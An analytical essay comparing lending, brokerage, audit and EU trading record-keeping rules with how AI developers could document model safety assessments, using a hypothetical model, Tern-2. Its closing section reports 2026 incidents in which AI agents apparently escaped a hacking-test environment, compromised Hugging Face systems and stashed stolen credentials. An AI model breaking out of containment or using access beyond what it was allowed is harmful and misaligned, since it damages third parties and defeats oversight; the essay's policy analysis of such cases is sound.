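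Two of these rules would work for AI developers almost unchanged. A transcript supports a test score as a W-2 supports an income figure, so a rule modelled on Regulation Z would make Tern-2's developer keep its 2,000 transcripts as well as the 63 percent score. The test descriptions that the EU's code of practice requires are more like the income figure. Under the ban on empty reasons, a release memo whose only justification was "We consider the remaining risk acceptable" would fail for the same reason as a letter telling Reyes that her score was too low.

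### The register

Regulation C's register is a useful example for anyone worried about missing test runs, because lenders must enter even the applications they refused, those that applicants withdrew and those they closed as incomplete. The lender gives each application its own identifier, submits the register by 1 March of the following year and states the total number of entries. Under the CFPB's *§ 1003.5 Disclosure and reporting*, a representative who knows the data must certify that the data are accurate and complete, and the lender must keep a copy for at least three years. The public can download a version that the CFPB has edited to protect applicants' privacy.

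An AI developer could treat its list of test runs the same way and have a named person certify that the list is complete. Publishing an edited version would reveal little that could help an attacker.

Such a list would be weaker evidence than a lender's register, though. If the lender leaves Reyes out of the register, she can use her dated letter to prove that she applied. No applicant holds similar proof of a discarded test run, so only run numbers and computing records could reveal that it is missing.

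Cost isn't a strong objection to keeping these records. NCRC (2026), a coalition of community groups that uses the mortgage data heavily, cites a 2023 CFPB report that put the ongoing cost of Regulation C at $0.47 per application for large lenders, $11 for medium ones and $42 for small ones, in 2018 dollars. NCRC wants to keep the register, so it has a reason to quote low figures, but these figures are the CFPB's own. Regulation C relieves some small lenders. Banks with assets of $59 million or less are exempt from collecting data in 2026, and banks and credit unions that make fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages a year can usually leave out some items, including the credit score and the reason for refusal. AI testing software logs each run automatically, so a developer's cost per entry would probably be closer to the large lenders' figure.

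### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB has narrowed what Regulation B prohibits. It proposed the rule in November 2025 and issued it in April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three changes. The most important is that the CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't prohibit disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The other two changes concern credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and statements that discourage people from applying.

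None of the three removes the duty to keep records. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in the version that took effect in July, still has its section on record retention. But examiners use the records differently. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An examiner who finds that the debt-ratio limit excludes far more Black applicants than white ones may now have no case under Regulation B.

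The courts could reverse this. Fair-housing groups and two firms sued in May 2026, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit in October. A lender that refused someone on the day the rule took effect can delete the file in August 2028, possibly before the appeals end. The National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* argues that lenders who followed the new rule in good faith would escape liability even if a court struck it down. The missing files would then matter less for damages, but nobody could use them to study the policy's effects.

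AI developers face a similar problem, and probably a worse one, because ideas about which abilities are dangerous keep changing. A file that contains only the conclusions reached at the time will be of little use to someone with a new question. With Tern-2's transcripts, a later reader can answer questions that nobody thought of in 2026.

A separate CFPB rule on small-business lending, published in May 2026, drops the reason for refusal and the price of the loan from the data that lenders must report. It applies from January 2028 and covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100 in the earlier version, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). Lenders must still give business applicants their reasons, at least on request, so an examiner could find the reasons in individual files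 but couldn't search the reported data for patterns in them.

The requirement for proof of a borrower's ability to repay has not changed so far. In June, Furlan Nunes (2026) reported in *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB* that the CFPB might reconsider it. The CFPB's request for comments in July mostly concerned disclosures, waiting periods and the right to cancel, and the National Law Review's *CFPB Seeks Comment on Changes to Mortgage Disclosure and Rescission Requirements* (2026) notes that the request changed no current duty.

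### The self-test privilege

A lender that suspects its staff of discriminating can test for it, and a legal privilege stops opponents from obtaining or using certain information about the test. Without the privilege, results that confirmed the suspicion could become the best evidence against the lender in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing. Congress created the privilege by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) added the details to Regulation B.

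Suppose Reyes's lender sends 100 pairs of testers to its branches to ask about a mortgage. Each pair has one Black and one white tester with the same invented income and debts. The staff treat both testers alike in 70 pairs, give the white tester more help in 24, and give the Black tester more help in 6. If the staff had no preference, each of the 30 unequal pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 24 or more favoring the white tester would be less than one in a thousand.

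The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* protects a lender's test only if the test is voluntary, the lender designed it specifically to check compliance with the act, and it creates facts that the lender couldn't get from its existing loan records. Testers create such facts, but a lender that found the same pattern through a statistical analysis of its old loan files would get no protection.

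When the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must also identify the likely cause, assess how far the problem extends, and take steps that are reasonably likely to fix it, such as retraining staff or changing a policy. It must compensate a real applicant whom the test identifies as a victim, but not the testers. After a test like this one, it doesn't have to search its old files for other people its staff may have turned away.

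If the lender meets these conditions, no government agency can obtain or use the results when it examines compliance with the act, and neither agencies nor applicants can use them in a lawsuit under it. The protection also covers the raw data, drafts, workpapers, analysis and opinions. It doesn't cover the fact that the lender ran a test, or the test's dates, method and scope, and it doesn't apply in cases brought only under a state fair-lending law. After a court finds a violation, or the lender admits one, the results can be used to help determine the penalty.

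Despite the privilege, the lender must keep all recorded information about the test for 25 months after completing it, including the method, results, analysis and any corrective action. It must keep this information longer during an investigation or lawsuit. The lender loses the privilege if it can't produce records that a judge needs to decide whether the privilege applies, if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, or if it uses the results in its own defence. It can show them to an outside auditor or consultant who works for it on compliance without losing the privilege.

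This arrangement is clever because it protects the lender only if the record exists. Under California's ban on misleading statements, by contrast, a developer can benefit from deleting a record.

#### Does liability discourage testing?

Creating proof that a developer knew about a flaw can remove its financial incentive to test for one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an optional test of Tern-2 costs $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw before release would cost the developer $5 million, while leaving it in the released model would cost an average of $30 million in damages and lost business. The test is then worth 0.1 × (30 − 5) − 1, or $1.5 million, to the developer. But if finding the flaw also creates proof that the developer knew about it, and this adds $15 million to what the developer expects to pay in court over earlier versions, the value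 of the test falls to 0.1 × (30 − 5 − 15) − 1, or zero.

In the same example, removing liability altogether would be a mistake, because much of the $30 million is itself liability. If the flaw would cost the developer only $10 million, the developer would lose half a million dollars by running the test, even with no legal risk from the record. A privilege is meant to remove the $15 million but not the $30 million.

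A developer might also run the test but discuss the result only by phone. Regulation B addresses this by protecting drafts and opinions as well as final reports, so employees can write down what they think. But companies can already keep such material confidential by having their lawyers direct the work. The CFPB lets lenders claim attorney-client privilege in addition to the self-test privilege, and attorney-client privilege doesn't require them to fix anything, which probably makes the self-test privilege less attractive. It is hard to tell how much extra testing the self-test privilege has produced, because a lender that published its results would lose the protection.

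#### A similar privilege for AI developers

Copying Regulation B unchanged would hide too much. In lending, the privilege covers an extra test while the ordinary loan files remain available, so Reyes could still prove discrimination without the testers. An AI model has no equivalent of the loan files before its release, and the tests are most of the evidence. Nearly all of them create new facts, so they would meet that part of the definition. If someone used Tern-2 to make a pathogen, the victims' lawyers could learn that the developer had run a biology test with 200 questions in May, but not that the model had scored 63 percent. They might not get the analysis in the Capabilities Report either.

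Copying the lending privilege for AI assessments would also discourage system cards. Tern-2's card discloses the 63 percent figure publicly, which would end the protection under the lending rule, so a developer that wanted to keep the protection would publish less. Because the lending privilege covers only voluntary tests, a copy would not protect the evaluations that the EU's AI Act already requires.

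A narrower version might be useful. It would cover only tests that neither the law nor the developer's own safety framework requires, and the developer would have to register each one as an extra test before running it. Regulators and auditors could read everything, but people suing the developer couldn't use the results as evidence. The developer would have to keep the full record and deal with any problem by a deadline, and it would lose the protection if it relied on the test to justify a release. A retest of checkpoint 47 would be a good candidate, since nobody required it and it could have produced an unfavorable result.

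Even under this version, injured people would lose some evidence, and developers would have a reason to put fewer tests in their frameworks so that more tests counted as extra. It would also be harder to decide when a developer has to act. A lender must act when it has probably broken the law, but the American AI laws let developers set their own thresholds, and a developer could set them too high. For the most important tests, a legal duty seems better than a privilege, because a company can't avoid a required test out of fear of the result.

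### Model risk management in banks

Reyes's file shows that she scored 230 points, but not how well the scorecard predicts who will repay. For 15 years, American bank regulators addressed that question in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

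SR 11-7 called for banks to keep an inventory of models that were in use, under development or recently retired. The inventory recorded each model's purpose, any limits on its use, who was responsible for it and when it was last validated. An AI developer's inventory would include checkpoints 41 and 47 and the low-refusal variant. If it followed the banks' practice, it would also include the model that graded the biology test and the monitor for dangerous requests, since decisions depend on both. Somebody would then have had to validate the grader before the team used it, and might have caught its error.

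Banks' documentation had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limits and its main assumptions. A good assessment file should meet a similar standard. SR 11-7 said that developers may not enjoy writing this documentation and suggested that banks give them incentives to do it well.

Validation was mainly the job of people who hadn't built the model, didn't use it and had no stake in whether it passed. They checked whether its design was sound, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with actual outcomes. They were also supposed to provide "effective challenge", which SR 11-7 described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limits and get changes made. Effective challenge depended on their incentives, competence and influence in the bank.

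Influence is the easiest of these to check from records. If validators raised 40 objections in a year and the model's owners accepted none, either the models were excellent or the validators had no power. An AI developer could likewise record each objection, the reply and any change that followed. For Tern-2, this record would include the biologist's complaint about the grader and the corrected score. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence in a similar way, but the company's leaders can decide without it, so a record of when they did would be useful.

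#### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC issued the same text to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on how to examine credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In the new guidance, the regulators ask banks to match their effort to the risk of each model. The guidance sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

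The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The regulators explained that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). The guidance still covers other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out, so a bank that uses machine learning to predict defaults should still follow it. Protiviti reports that the regulators promised a separate request for information on AI models.

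The current bank guidance doesn't apply to models like those of frontier developers, even when a bank uses one. This exclusion is only weak evidence against using the guidance as a template for those developers. Rapid changes in AI make detailed rules harder to write, but requirements for a list of models, a readable description of each and a reviewer with no stake in the outcome don't depend on how the models work.

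Regulation B has no such exclusion. If a bank used Tern-2 to assess Reyes's application and refused it, the bank would still have to give her the actual reasons. A scorecard makes those reasons easy to find, since anyone can compare the points. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match what caused its answer, and a bank that copied that explanation into the letter might break the rule without knowing it.

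### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The high-risk rules cover the finished system and its use, while separate articles cover developers of the underlying general-purpose models. A company that sells a credit-scoring system must write technical documentation before the sale and keep it for ten years after placing the system on the market. The system must also log events automatically while it runs. The seller and the lender must each keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Banks keep these records as part of the files that financial law already requires.

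These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027.

| Rule | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months from the notice, for consumers |
| Regulation B | Everything recorded about a self-test | 25 months from the test's completion |
| Regulation C | Copy of the annual register | Three years |
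| Regulation Z | Evidence of ability to repay | Three years from the loan's closing |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Documentation of the credit-scoring system | Ten years from placing on the market |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Automatic logs | Six months |

EU rules require descriptions of a system to be kept far longer than logs of what it did. If a European applicant complained nine months after a refusal, the documentation would explain how the system was supposed to work, but the log of her case might be gone unless another law required longer retention. American rules require the lender to keep an applicant's papers for longer, but don't clearly require it to keep the scorecard. An investigator needs records of both the decision and the system behind it to be kept for the same period, and likewise needs Tern-2's transcripts to be kept for as long as the checkpoint that produced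 them.

### Thousands of loans and one release

A bank can test its scorecard by waiting to see how many borrowers default. Suppose it makes 10,000 loans and the scorecard predicts that 4 percent of the borrowers will default. If the prediction is right and the defaults are independent, there is a 95 percent chance that between about 360 and 440 borrowers will default. If 520 default, the bank has to investigate, though the cause may be the economy rather than the scorecard, since defaults rise together in a recession.

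Nobody can check a release decision this way. Suppose Tern-2's developer believes the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, and the real chance is 1 in 100. Under either figure, the most likely result is no attack. Over twenty releases with the same risk, the chance of seeing no attack would be 98 percent if the developer were right and 82 percent if the real chance were 1 in 100. The developer would need about 300 releases without an attack to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 in 100, and by then the models would have little in common.

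The law can require less explanation from lenders because they can learn from outcomes. The CFPB lets a lender cite the age of an applicant's car as a reason for refusal, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, and the lender doesn't have to explain why it counted against her. If old cars don't predict defaults, the bank's own data should eventually show it. Tern-2's developer has no such data on mass-casualty attacks, so it has to explain in its file why a score of 60 percent on laboratory questions is evidence about the danger, and readers have to judge that argument on its merits.

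Even lenders see only some of the outcomes of their decisions. Reyes never got her mortgage, so nobody will know whether she would have repaid it. Similarly, when a developer withholds a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm after release.

Some parts of an assessment resemble lending because they consist of many small decisions that someone can check. The grader marked 2,000 answers, and after release the monitor judges a stream of requests. Suppose the release memo depends on the monitor missing fewer than 2 percent of dangerous requests. The developer could plant 1,000 dangerous requests in the traffic, much as a lender sends testers to its branches, and expect at most about 20 misses if the monitor meets that condition. If the monitor missed 35, it would almost certainly have failed the condition. The developer would need to log the monitor's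 verdict on each planted request and which version of the monitor gave it.

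## What brokers, company auditors and trading firms must keep

Lending rules mostly concern formal documents, such as applications and refusal letters. The rules for brokers, company auditors and trading firms also cover records of how people do their work. Brokers must keep their staff's business messages, auditors must keep evidence against their own conclusions, and European trading firms must record who changed their software. For Tern-2, the equivalents would be the biologist's message about the grader, the first score of 57 percent, and the correction that raised it to 63.

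### Brokers and Rule 17a-4

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets. Its Rule 17a-3 lists records that brokers have to make, and Rule 17a-4 covers how they must keep those records and many others. The periods vary by type of record, as the text in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* shows:

| Record | Minimum period |
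|---|---|
| Daily records of trades, and ledgers | Six years |
| Business messages, including internal ones | Three years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | Three years after the broker stops using them |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | Life of the business |

Brokers must keep the records in the first two rows easily accessible for the first two years. A broker that leaves the business must still keep its records for the rest of each period. An AI laboratory could run out of money while people are still using its models, so a rule for developers would need a similar provision.

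When the SEC's staff ask for a record, the broker must promptly supply a legible, true and complete copy. It must be able to download electronic records both in a form people can read and in one software can use. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party also signs a promise to supply the records if the firm fails to. An AI developer could easily adopt these rules. A regulator would then have a named person to call, and wouldn't receive transcripts that only the developer's own software can open.

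A smaller provision would also suit AI testing. A broker doesn't have to store its reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts for the usual 18 months if it can generate them again on request. If the new reports look different because the broker has since changed its computer system, it has to explain each change that affected them. Tern-2's developer could likewise recreate its tables of results from the stored attempts, as long as it recorded every later change to the scoring software.

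Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, brokers that kept electronic records had to use write-once storage. The amended rule, published in Federal Register (2022), also lets them use ordinary storage if the system keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must name the person responsible, where there is one, and contain enough information to re-create the original record. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) explains the new option as a response to two decades of advances in record-keeping technology.

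Suppose Tern-2's developer had followed this rule when it rescored the biology test. Write-once storage would have kept the 120 mistaken rejections unchanged and added the corrections as new records. An audit trail would have shown each corrected record as a pass, with a history of the earlier rejection, when it was changed and who changed it. A reader could recover the score of 57 percent either way. The audit trail is more convenient for a team that often revises its work, but it is only as reliable as the software that keeps it, so a developer that uses one has more reason to deposit hashes with an outsider.

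Whichever option a broker chooses, its system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. This check could catch a message that the system received and then lost, but not one that never reached the system. Dozens of financial firms broke the rule because messages never reached their systems.

#### Business messages on private phones

Rule 17a-4 covers every message sent or received that relates to a broker's "business as such", including messages between colleagues. Staff at many firms discussed business by text message and WhatsApp, which their employers' archives didn't capture. Regulators call these messages "off-channel" communications.

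Finance Magnates reports that JPMorgan paid $200 million in December 2021 and that 16 firms paid a total of $1.1 billion in 2022, including $125 million each from Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS. In 2024, Raymond James agreed to pay $50 million and RBC Capital Markets $45 million, according to *SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement* in The Bond Buyer. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, or about $24 million per action.

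The SEC published those totals in April 2026 to criticise the cases behind them. Under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, the agency says the cases identified no direct harm to investors, rested on a misreading of the law and wasted its resources. Atkins called this use of the rule a "dragnet", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Robust Pipeline of Rules Ahead* (2026).

The duty still applies, though. The SEC has refused several firms' requests to soften their earlier settlements (Holland & Knight, 2025). Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, warns brokers not to mistake the SEC's new priorities for a change in what regulators care about.

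The rule may soon become narrower. The phrase "business as such" has been in it since 1961 without a definition, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, and the SEC's July 2026 agenda includes a plan to clarify it, which the SEC labels "deregulatory". Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* gives October 2026 as the expected date but adds that most practitioners don't take such dates seriously. The SEC appears not to have published a proposal by early December. Its work on the separate rule for investment advisers was slightly further along. Corso (2026), in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, reported on 30 November that the SEC had told the White House it might soon propose to ease those requirements.

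The vagueness of the rule is a better argument against the penalties than the absence of proven harm, which is a weak argument because nobody can assess the harm from a message they can't read. A firm can't easily train its staff to follow a phrase that its regulator hasn't defined in 65 years. Still, Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* credits the penalties with improving firms' efforts to keep records.

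The SEC said in 2001, in a statement Sidley quotes, that whether a firm must keep a message depends on its content and audience, whatever the medium. AI developers could adopt the same principle. The biologist's message about Tern-2's grader would then belong in the file whether she sent it by email, on Slack or from her own phone. A rule that named particular systems would be out of date within a few years, and staff who wanted privacy could avoid it by using an app it didn't name.

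The breadth of the brokers' rule suits AI assessments less well. Under a similar rule, developers would have to keep every message about an assessment, casual chat as well as important findings such as a broken grader. A duty to file only the messages that changed the plan, a score or the decision is harder to enforce, because an employee who leaves a message out can always claim that it changed nothing. A developer could reduce both problems by holding assessment discussions in a few designated channels and archiving those automatically. Someone would then pick out the important messages for the assessment file, and an auditor who doubted the selection could check the archive.

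AI developers would also be unlikely to face comparable penalties. The average off-channel penalty is about 24 times California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

### Company auditors

#### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, used a network of separate entities to keep debt out of its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. The Supreme Court described what happened to the audit records in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005).

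Andersen's written policy called for a single central file for each client, containing only information that supported the firm's work. It also prohibited staff from destroying related information when someone threatened to sue. On 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced a large loss, an Andersen lawyer suggested in an email that it might be useful to remind the Enron team of the policy. The SEC soon began asking Enron questions. On 23 October, Andersen's lead partner on the account told the team to comply with the policy, and they began destroying large numbers of paper and electronic documents. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

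A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

Andersen's policy had two flaws that an AI developer could easily repeat. It made the central file one-sided by excluding notes that cast doubt on the audit, since they didn't support the firm's work. It also let people at Andersen decide when to stop destroying documents, and some of them had reason to fear what the documents would show. Tern-2's safety team would be in the same position if it could delete old transcripts until it judged that a lawsuit was likely.

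Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law about six weeks after the verdict. Section 802 made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't begun. It also required auditors of public companies to keep their workpapers for five years. Under another section, a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), had to require seven years, and the SEC also chose seven in its rule implementing section 802.

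The criminal part of section 802 applies to everyone, including AI developers. An employee who deleted Tern-2's transcripts to frustrate a federal investigation could go to prison, but prosecutors would have to prove intent. If the developer's software deleted all transcripts after 90 days, and nobody had an investigation in mind when setting it up, the deletion would not be this crime. Auditors have a separate duty to keep their workpapers, which applies whatever their motives for deleting them. American AI laws impose no equivalent duty for test records.

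#### The experienced auditor

The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, applies to the auditor's workpapers, while other laws cover the company's own books. The workpapers must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, when, what it found and what it concluded. They must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both. The wording has hardly changed since the original standard, published in Federal Register (2004).

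Several of the detailed requirements would improve an AI assessment file:

- Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusions on important matters, along with a record of how they dealt with it. This reverses Andersen's policy. Tern-2's developer would have to keep the 57 percent.
- A team member who disagrees with a final conclusion should document the disagreement. The dissenter therefore writes the note, which is better than relying on the colleague who won the argument to summarise it.
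- If an auditor checks a sample, the workpapers must identify it. One of the PCAOB's examples is to take every 40th invoice from number 452 onwards. Someone who checked every 40th of Tern-2's 2,000 transcripts, starting with number 17, would read 50, and a later reader could pull out the same 50.
- When part of the file is missing, the auditor can't fill the gap by explaining from memory that the work took place. A spoken explanation may clarify written evidence but can't replace it.
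- The office that signs the report must first obtain certain documents from any other auditors who took part, including important findings that contradict the conclusion. A developer that used outside evaluators could have the same duty before it signed the release memo.

The auditor must finish the work and the supervisors must finish their reviews before the report comes out. The team then has 14 days to assemble the final file. Federal Register (2024) describes how the PCAOB cut this from 45 days, first for the largest firms and a year later for the rest. After the deadline, nobody may remove anything from the file. Any document added later must show the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it.

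An AI developer could copy the deadline almost word for word. Suppose it releases Tern-2 on 15 July and closes the file on 29 July. In September, an engineer finds the logs of two crashed test runs on an old server. She adds them with a dated note, so a reader can see that the chief executive didn't have them when he signed the memo. If the file never closed, she could add them to the May logs without a note, and a reader could wrongly conclude that everyone had known about the crashes all along.

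The seven years normally run from the date the auditor lets the company use the report. If there is no report, they run from the end of the main work, or from the day work stopped if the auditor abandons the job. A similar rule for AI would cover the records of a model that the developer decided not to release, which the EU's ten-year period does not.

#### Altered workpapers in Brazil

The ban on removing documents works only if someone can detect a breach. In December 2016, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, its largest penalty up to then, for knowingly issuing a false audit report on the airline Gol's 2010 accounts and then covering it up. The PCAOB found that partners had arranged for workpapers to be altered to hide the problems from its inspectors, and had then misled its investigators. It also sanctioned 12 of the firm's former partners and staff.

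The partners broke a clear rule, because the deadline for closing the file had passed long before the inspection. They were able to change the file because the firm held the only copy. If the firm had given the PCAOB a hash of the closed file, the inspectors could have detected the change within minutes. Company auditing never adopted that step, but an AI rule could include it from the start.

A hash wouldn't have helped with the original audit, because it was already false when the firm signed it. A team that learned of an inspection before the file closed could still tidy its records first, which is a good argument for a short deadline for closing the file.

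#### The missing accounting rules

AS 1215 works partly because auditors check companies against settled accounting rules. If a company books all the revenue from a three-year contract in the first year, those rules determine whether it may, and two experienced auditors who see the contract will usually agree. Auditors can therefore use their workpapers mainly to record the evidence.

AI evaluation has no such rules. Two experienced evaluators could follow every step in Tern-2's file and still disagree about whether 63 percent on laboratory questions means that the model could help a novice make a weapon. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and no standard required it to pick one method. It is also unclear who would count as the experienced reader. The PCAOB expects that person to understand auditing and to have studied the company's industry, and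 licensed accountants share years of training. AI evaluators come from machine learning, biology, security and other fields. A reader who can judge Tern-2's biology questions may not be able to tell whether the team prompted the model well.

A developer can still write for such a reader, but the file has to contain more than an auditor's workpapers. The team needs to explain why it chose its method and what the result would have been under the main alternatives, because the reader can't look those choices up in a rulebook. A biologist and a machine-learning engineer might have to read the file together.

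Settled standards would be useful, but companies can design things to only just meet them. Under the accounting rules of Enron's time, a company could keep certain entities off its balance sheet if outsiders put up at least 3 percent of the capital and some other conditions were met. Enron set up entities with that threshold in mind. If a future standard treated any model scoring below 60 percent on a certain biology test as safe, developers would have a strong incentive to produce models that score just under 60.

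### Algorithmic trading in the EU

European rules for trading software fit an AI developer's work most closely, because they cover testing a program before its release and controlling later changes. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that use software to decide when and how to send orders to a market.

Before such a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must have clear methods for developing and testing it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must run them in an environment separate from live trading. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the deployment, and the firm sets limits in advance, such as on the price, value and number of the algorithm's orders.

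The firm has to review and validate its systems once a year. The risk managers write a report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The review includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages the systems handled in the previous six months.

Article 5 also requires the firm to keep records from which it can determine who made each material change to the software, when they made it, who approved it, and what kind of change it was.

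#### Knight Capital's eighth server

An August 2012 accident at Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, shows why those four facts are useful. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers Knight was updating. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

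When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight's software made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The staff didn't know which server was at fault, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old function on those too.

Article 5's four facts might look like this for Knight's update and for the correction to Tern-2's grader, with invented details for the latter:

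| | Knight's update | Tern-2's grader |
|---|---|---|
| When | In stages from 27 July 2012 | 14 May |
| Who made the change | A technician | An evaluation engineer |
| Who approved it | No second technician reviewed it | The head of evaluations |
| What changed | New order-handling code on seven of eight servers | The grader no longer rejects answers because of their format; 120 more answers pass |

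The last row helps only if it describes what happened. Knight's technician presumably believed that he had updated all eight servers, so a log he wrote would have repeated the mistake. A program that hashed the software on each server and compared it with the approved version would have found the difference before the market opened. An AI developer could run the same check on the servers that host its model and safeguards. Without it, the developer might record that it had updated the monitor for dangerous requests when some servers still ran the old one.

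A log is also of little use if nobody reads it. Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error connected with the old function. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

#### Changes to a model

Much of an AI system is ordinary software or text, such as the prompts, the grader's instructions, the code that runs the tests, the monitor and the rules for who gets fuller access. The four facts fit these parts well. Software teams already use version control, which records the time, author and content of every change, so the main addition would be the name of the person who approved each change.

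Changes to the model itself are harder to describe. Training may have changed billions of numbers between checkpoints 41 and 47, and nobody can tell from a list of those changes what the model has learned to do. A trading firm can write "raised the maximum order size from 500 to 1,000 shares" and a reader will understand the effect. The closest equivalent for a model is a description of the training between the two checkpoints, with the results of the same tests on both. Tern-2's developer never tested checkpoint 47, so it could fill in the first three rows of the table but only half of the fourth.

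The regulation also leaves each firm to judge which changes are material. Knight's staff might well have called theirs routine, and an AI developer might say the same of a new sentence in a released model's system prompt. Since version control already records everything, a developer could log all changes and judge materiality only when deciding which ones need approval and new tests.

The rule on separate test environments is also worth copying, given the attacks on real websites during tests in 2026. The assessment file should describe how the developer isolated the test and include a log of any connections to outside systems.

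The stress test is a poorer fit for AI models. Regulators could require firms to test at twice the highest message volume because firms can count messages, and a system that copes with double the load will probably cope with the usual one. Nobody has a comparable measure of how hard attackers will try to misuse Tern-2. Its developer could double the number of jailbreak attempts from 500 to 1,000, but the second 500 would add very little if the same testers tried the same tricks.

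## How long AI assessment records should be kept

Lenders, brokers and auditors must keep records for between a year and the life of the business, but nobody chose those periods with AI in mind. In 2026, AI companies discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, in some cases months earlier, and those incidents are better evidence of how long AI assessment records should be kept.

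### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

The breach of Hugging Face began during a safety test in which OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. Agents got out of the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the break-in began.

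OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. By then, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

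Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records may not match exactly. Dubach, a blogger who summarised Hugging Face's reconstruction, puts the first root-level command (one with full control of the machine) on an outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists the first confirmed root access to a customer's sandbox at 11:34. These entries may describe different events, but an investigator would need both companies' logs to find out.

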